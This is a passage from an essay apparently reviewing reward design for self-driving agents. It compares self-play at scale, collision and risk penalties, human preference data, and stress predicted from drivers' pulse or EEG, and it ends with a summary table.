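In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) gave their agents much more practice, totaling 1.6 billion km of driving. They used self-play, in which copies of the same agent control all the road users, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the agent learns. Their reward combines terms for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and staying in lane with penalties for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and accelerating too sharply.

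The final agent averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. It also did well on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them. On the largest, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and by the researchers' own judgement it could have avoided only five. The agent was far more capable than any trained on predicted stress.

In that study, each simulated road user received randomly chosen reward weights, which were also given to the network as input, so one network learned to drive both cautiously and aggressively. The same approach would work for λ. A designer could train one agent across the whole range from 0 to 1, then choose the most suitable value.

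This scale of practice weakens one argument for predicted stress. McDuff and Kapoor wanted agents to learn from fewer crashes, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost of simulated driving at under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the full training run. Needing fewer crashes is still important when a robot has to learn in the physical world or in a slow simulator. Predicted stress may also be more useful to a deep Q-network than to these agents. Jaeger and colleagues used a different kind of algorithm, which learns from the sum of rewards over many steps, and they warn that Q-learning might struggle with a reward as sparse as theirs.

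Human data can still help agents trained by self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that agents that only maximize reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to training on 100 maps reduced the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. Adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Training on 1,000 maps without any human data reduced it to 5.8%. More varied roads therefore reduced collisions more than the recordings did, which is a reason to be cautious about results from McDuff and Kapoor's single maze.

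Comfort is a more promising use for predicted stress because it is hard to express as a formula. Jaeger and colleagues call it a subjective human feeling and acknowledge that their agent's driving might be uncomfortable in a real car. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like. The car stops safely, but the passenger is briefly afraid, which a collision penalty does not measure. A good stress predictor might capture that fear if researchers trained it on passengers and gave it the car's speed. The experiments so far measured collisions, progress and exploration, but not comfort.

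### What each approach needs, captures and misses

| Approach | What it needs | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collision penalty | A collision detector and a penalty size | Crashes | Near misses, and severity unless the penalty varies |
| Wall reward, McDuff and Kapoor | Exact distance to the wall | Closeness within about 3 metres | Speed and other road users |
| Risk penalty, Abouelazm and colleagues | Positions and speeds of nearby objects | Closeness, stopping distance and time to collision | Discomfort or fear not related to these measures |
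| Route completion, Jaeger and colleagues | A planned route, a fast simulator and a lot of training | Progress without serious errors | Near misses and how passengers feel |
| Self-play, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | A very fast simulator and several simple reward terms | Skilled interaction with varied traffic | Human habits and feelings that the reward leaves out |
| Human comparisons, Zhuang and colleagues | People to judge pairs of clips, about 10 hours of work | Any preference that viewers can express | Involuntary reactions at the wheel |
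| Predicted pulse amplitude, McDuff and Kapoor | Synchronized video and pulse recordings | Scenes that resemble those where drivers were tense | Speed, hazards drivers did not notice and situations missing from the recordings |
| Predicted brain response, Zhuang and colleagues | EEG recordings of drivers in each scenario | Scenes likely to produce a strong response to a sudden event | Slowly developing danger and scenarios missing from the recordings |
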